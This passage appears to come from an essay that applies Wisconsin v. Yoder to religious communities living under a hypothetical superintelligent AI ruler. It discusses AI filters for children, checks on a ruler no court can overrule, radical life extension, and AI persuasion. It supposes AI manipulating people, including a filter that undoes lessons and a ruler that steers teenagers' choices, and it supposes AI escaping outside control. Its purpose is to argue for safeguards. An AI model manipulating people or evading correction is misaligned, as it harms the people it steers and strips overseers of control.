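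That distinction works reasonably well for a mother or a preacher, but a filter could get around it by letting the outside teacher speak for an hour and then spending months undoing the lesson with arguments fitted to each child's fears. A class alone would therefore not protect the children. From about the age of twelve, each child should also be able to speak privately with someone outside the village, and the filter should not be able to record those conversations or question the child about them. Parents could still use the filter to keep violent films from a seven-year-old.

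### A ruler that no court can overrule

Wisconsin had to obey the Supreme Court when it lost Wisconsin v. Yoder. A superintelligent ruler might not have to obey anyone. It could then withdraw any exemption it had granted, and a community that refused its rule would have no way to enforce its rights, even if it won every argument about them.

*All Watched Over* (2026), a post on computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog Windows on Theory, objects to AI dictators, even kind ones. It responds partly to a passage in which Amodei, while stressing his uncertainty, imagines AI systems distributing resources according to what they think people should be rewarded for. Barak compares this to a parent providing for children and deciding how to reward or punish them. He credits the success of the United States to checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents, and thinks nobody, including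 the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that even a ruler that never made mistakes would need checks, because a technically correct decision by an AI lacks legitimacy without due process. The villagers could accept that the ruler had correctly predicted what would make their children happiest and still object that they had no part in deciding whether happiness was the right goal.

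Wisconsin had little evidence about the particular children in *Yoder*, but a superintelligent ruler could produce a detailed forecast for every child in the village, and no villager would be able to check whether it was correct. Strict scrutiny would protect the villagers much less if only the government could judge the proof, so they would need independent experts, probably with capable AI systems of their own.

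The lack of outside control over the ruler strengthens the case for leaving adults alone, because nobody could correct the ruler if it began to treat their religion as an illness. It also favors narrow rules about children over a broad power to do whatever is best for them. It does little for the case of the parents of the girl with leukemia, because they can see for themselves that children who get the injection live, without having to trust the ruler's opinion about anything else.

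People might keep some control over a superintelligent ruler, either through courts that could overrule it or by dividing authority among several AI systems, and then much more of *Yoder* would apply. But they would have to arrange this before handing over power. Tegmark's dictator makes room for religious sectors partly because its creators made it value human diversity. A religious minority that wanted the same protection would have to ask for it while people could still decide what the AI would value.

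### Centuries of life instead of two years of school

An Amish girl who needed two years to catch up on the schooling she had missed would lose about 3 percent of a sixty-year adult life. But if people who accept the ruler's medicine live to 800 and villagers still die at about 80, a villager who never accepts it gives up nine-tenths of the life she could have had.

That makes it more important for children to reach adulthood with the choice still open, but it doesn't mean the ruler should start treating them for aging at six. If it can reverse aging, a woman who leaves the village at seventy could become young again. In that respect she would be better off than an Amish woman who leaves at forty and can't get her twenties back. The main risk of waiting is that someone will die before changing her mind. If one young adult in a thousand died each year, about 1.2 percent of those who put off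 the decision from 18 to 30 would die before making it.

The difference in lifespan would also make leaving more painful. A son who accepted the medicine would outlive his parents, his brothers and their grandchildren by centuries. Some people would probably stay in the village because they couldn't bear that, and they shouldn't be counted as contented members.

The greatest danger to the adults is that the ruler might regard them as children. If outsiders used its technology to improve their judgment, a villager of ordinary intelligence might look incompetent beside them. Amodei's worry that people will refuse tools that would help them decide better could then become an excuse to decide for them. To prevent this, the test of competence for adults should stay the same as it is today, however intelligent everyone else becomes. A farmer who understands that he will die without treatment, and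 can explain why he refuses it, should be free to refuse.

### Easy to leave, and easy to steer

A superintelligent ruler could solve some problems that American and Canadian courts haven't been able to solve. For example, it could pay expelled Hutterites without taking property from their colony. It could also house a mother of seven near the village and pay for her training, so that she wouldn't have to choose between her conscience and feeding her children.

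This favors exemptions for adults. If leaving were easy and safe, a decision to stay would be much better evidence that someone valued the community's way of life. It wouldn't be conclusive because, as Slate Star Codex pointed out, people often stay where their families and friends are even when nothing else stops them from leaving.

The ruler could also steer the choice. It might know what to say to make a lonely fourteen-year-old leave the community or stay, and it could do either without lying. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* notes that researchers still understand little about how AI agents reshape people's preferences, and cites clinical reports of delusions associated with long conversations with language models. Those cases are extreme, and most persuasion would be harder to notice.

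A milder form of the problem already exists in public schools. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) reports that several American school districts have introduced mental-health chatbots for thousands of pupils, partly to help them control their emotions. It uses *Yoder* to argue that communities have a right to preserve their moral norms when public institutions use AI to shape people. This reading is broader than Burger's opinion. After *Mahmoud*, however, parents might well win an opt-out from a chatbot that gave young children moral advice contrary to their religion.

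The safest course for the village would be to keep the ruler out of conversations about leaving. Former members could explain what life is like outside, using a description that the villagers had read beforehand and had a chance to answer. Researchers could also try several accurate versions of the description in similar villages. If 5 percent of teenagers left after hearing one version and 40 percent after hearing another, the difference would mostly reflect the wording, and nobody should treat either number as a measure of what the teenagers wanted.

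### Nearly total isolation

Separatist parents have always found it hard to shield their children from the outside world. They have to find suitable books, watch their children's friends and persuade teenagers to stay when they may have seen something better. Isolation may also leave their children without the qualifications and contacts they need to earn a good living. AI could do most of the watching and teaching. If nobody needed a job, poor preparation for work would no longer give young people or their parents a reason to turn to the outside world.

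People who work on AI safety disagree about how many sealed communities would result. Optimists expect the law to stop anyone from selling a system that keeps its users from ever speaking to an honest AI. They think a patient conversation with an honest one would eventually get through to most people. Pessimists answer that parents will want a filter to supervise such conversations, since dishonest AIs will also try to reach their children. They add that the United States already lets parents teach their children at home, and that many believers would knowingly choose an AI that protected their faith over one that might weaken it.

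The pessimists are right that wanting to filter outside media could be reasonable. An AI that could write a perfect sermon for the village could also write an advertisement that a ten-year-old couldn't resist. That would be harder to escape than the story in a school reader that worried Vicki Frost, because her daughter could close the book. If outside media became that manipulative, even secular parents would want some protection, so a ban on all filters would harm the children it was supposed to free.

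Total isolation is still a strong reason against granting an exemption. Courts and philosophers could tolerate a good deal of one-sided teaching among the Amish partly because their children also encountered other influences. If AI removed those influences, the private line to an outsider would have to provide the exposure that children now get from neighbors, customers and chance meetings.

Refusing the ruler's medicine would make the village less closed in one respect, because its elders would die and their children could change the rules. If a sect accepted centuries of life but kept its filter, the same bishop might still be choosing what every child may read in the year 3000.
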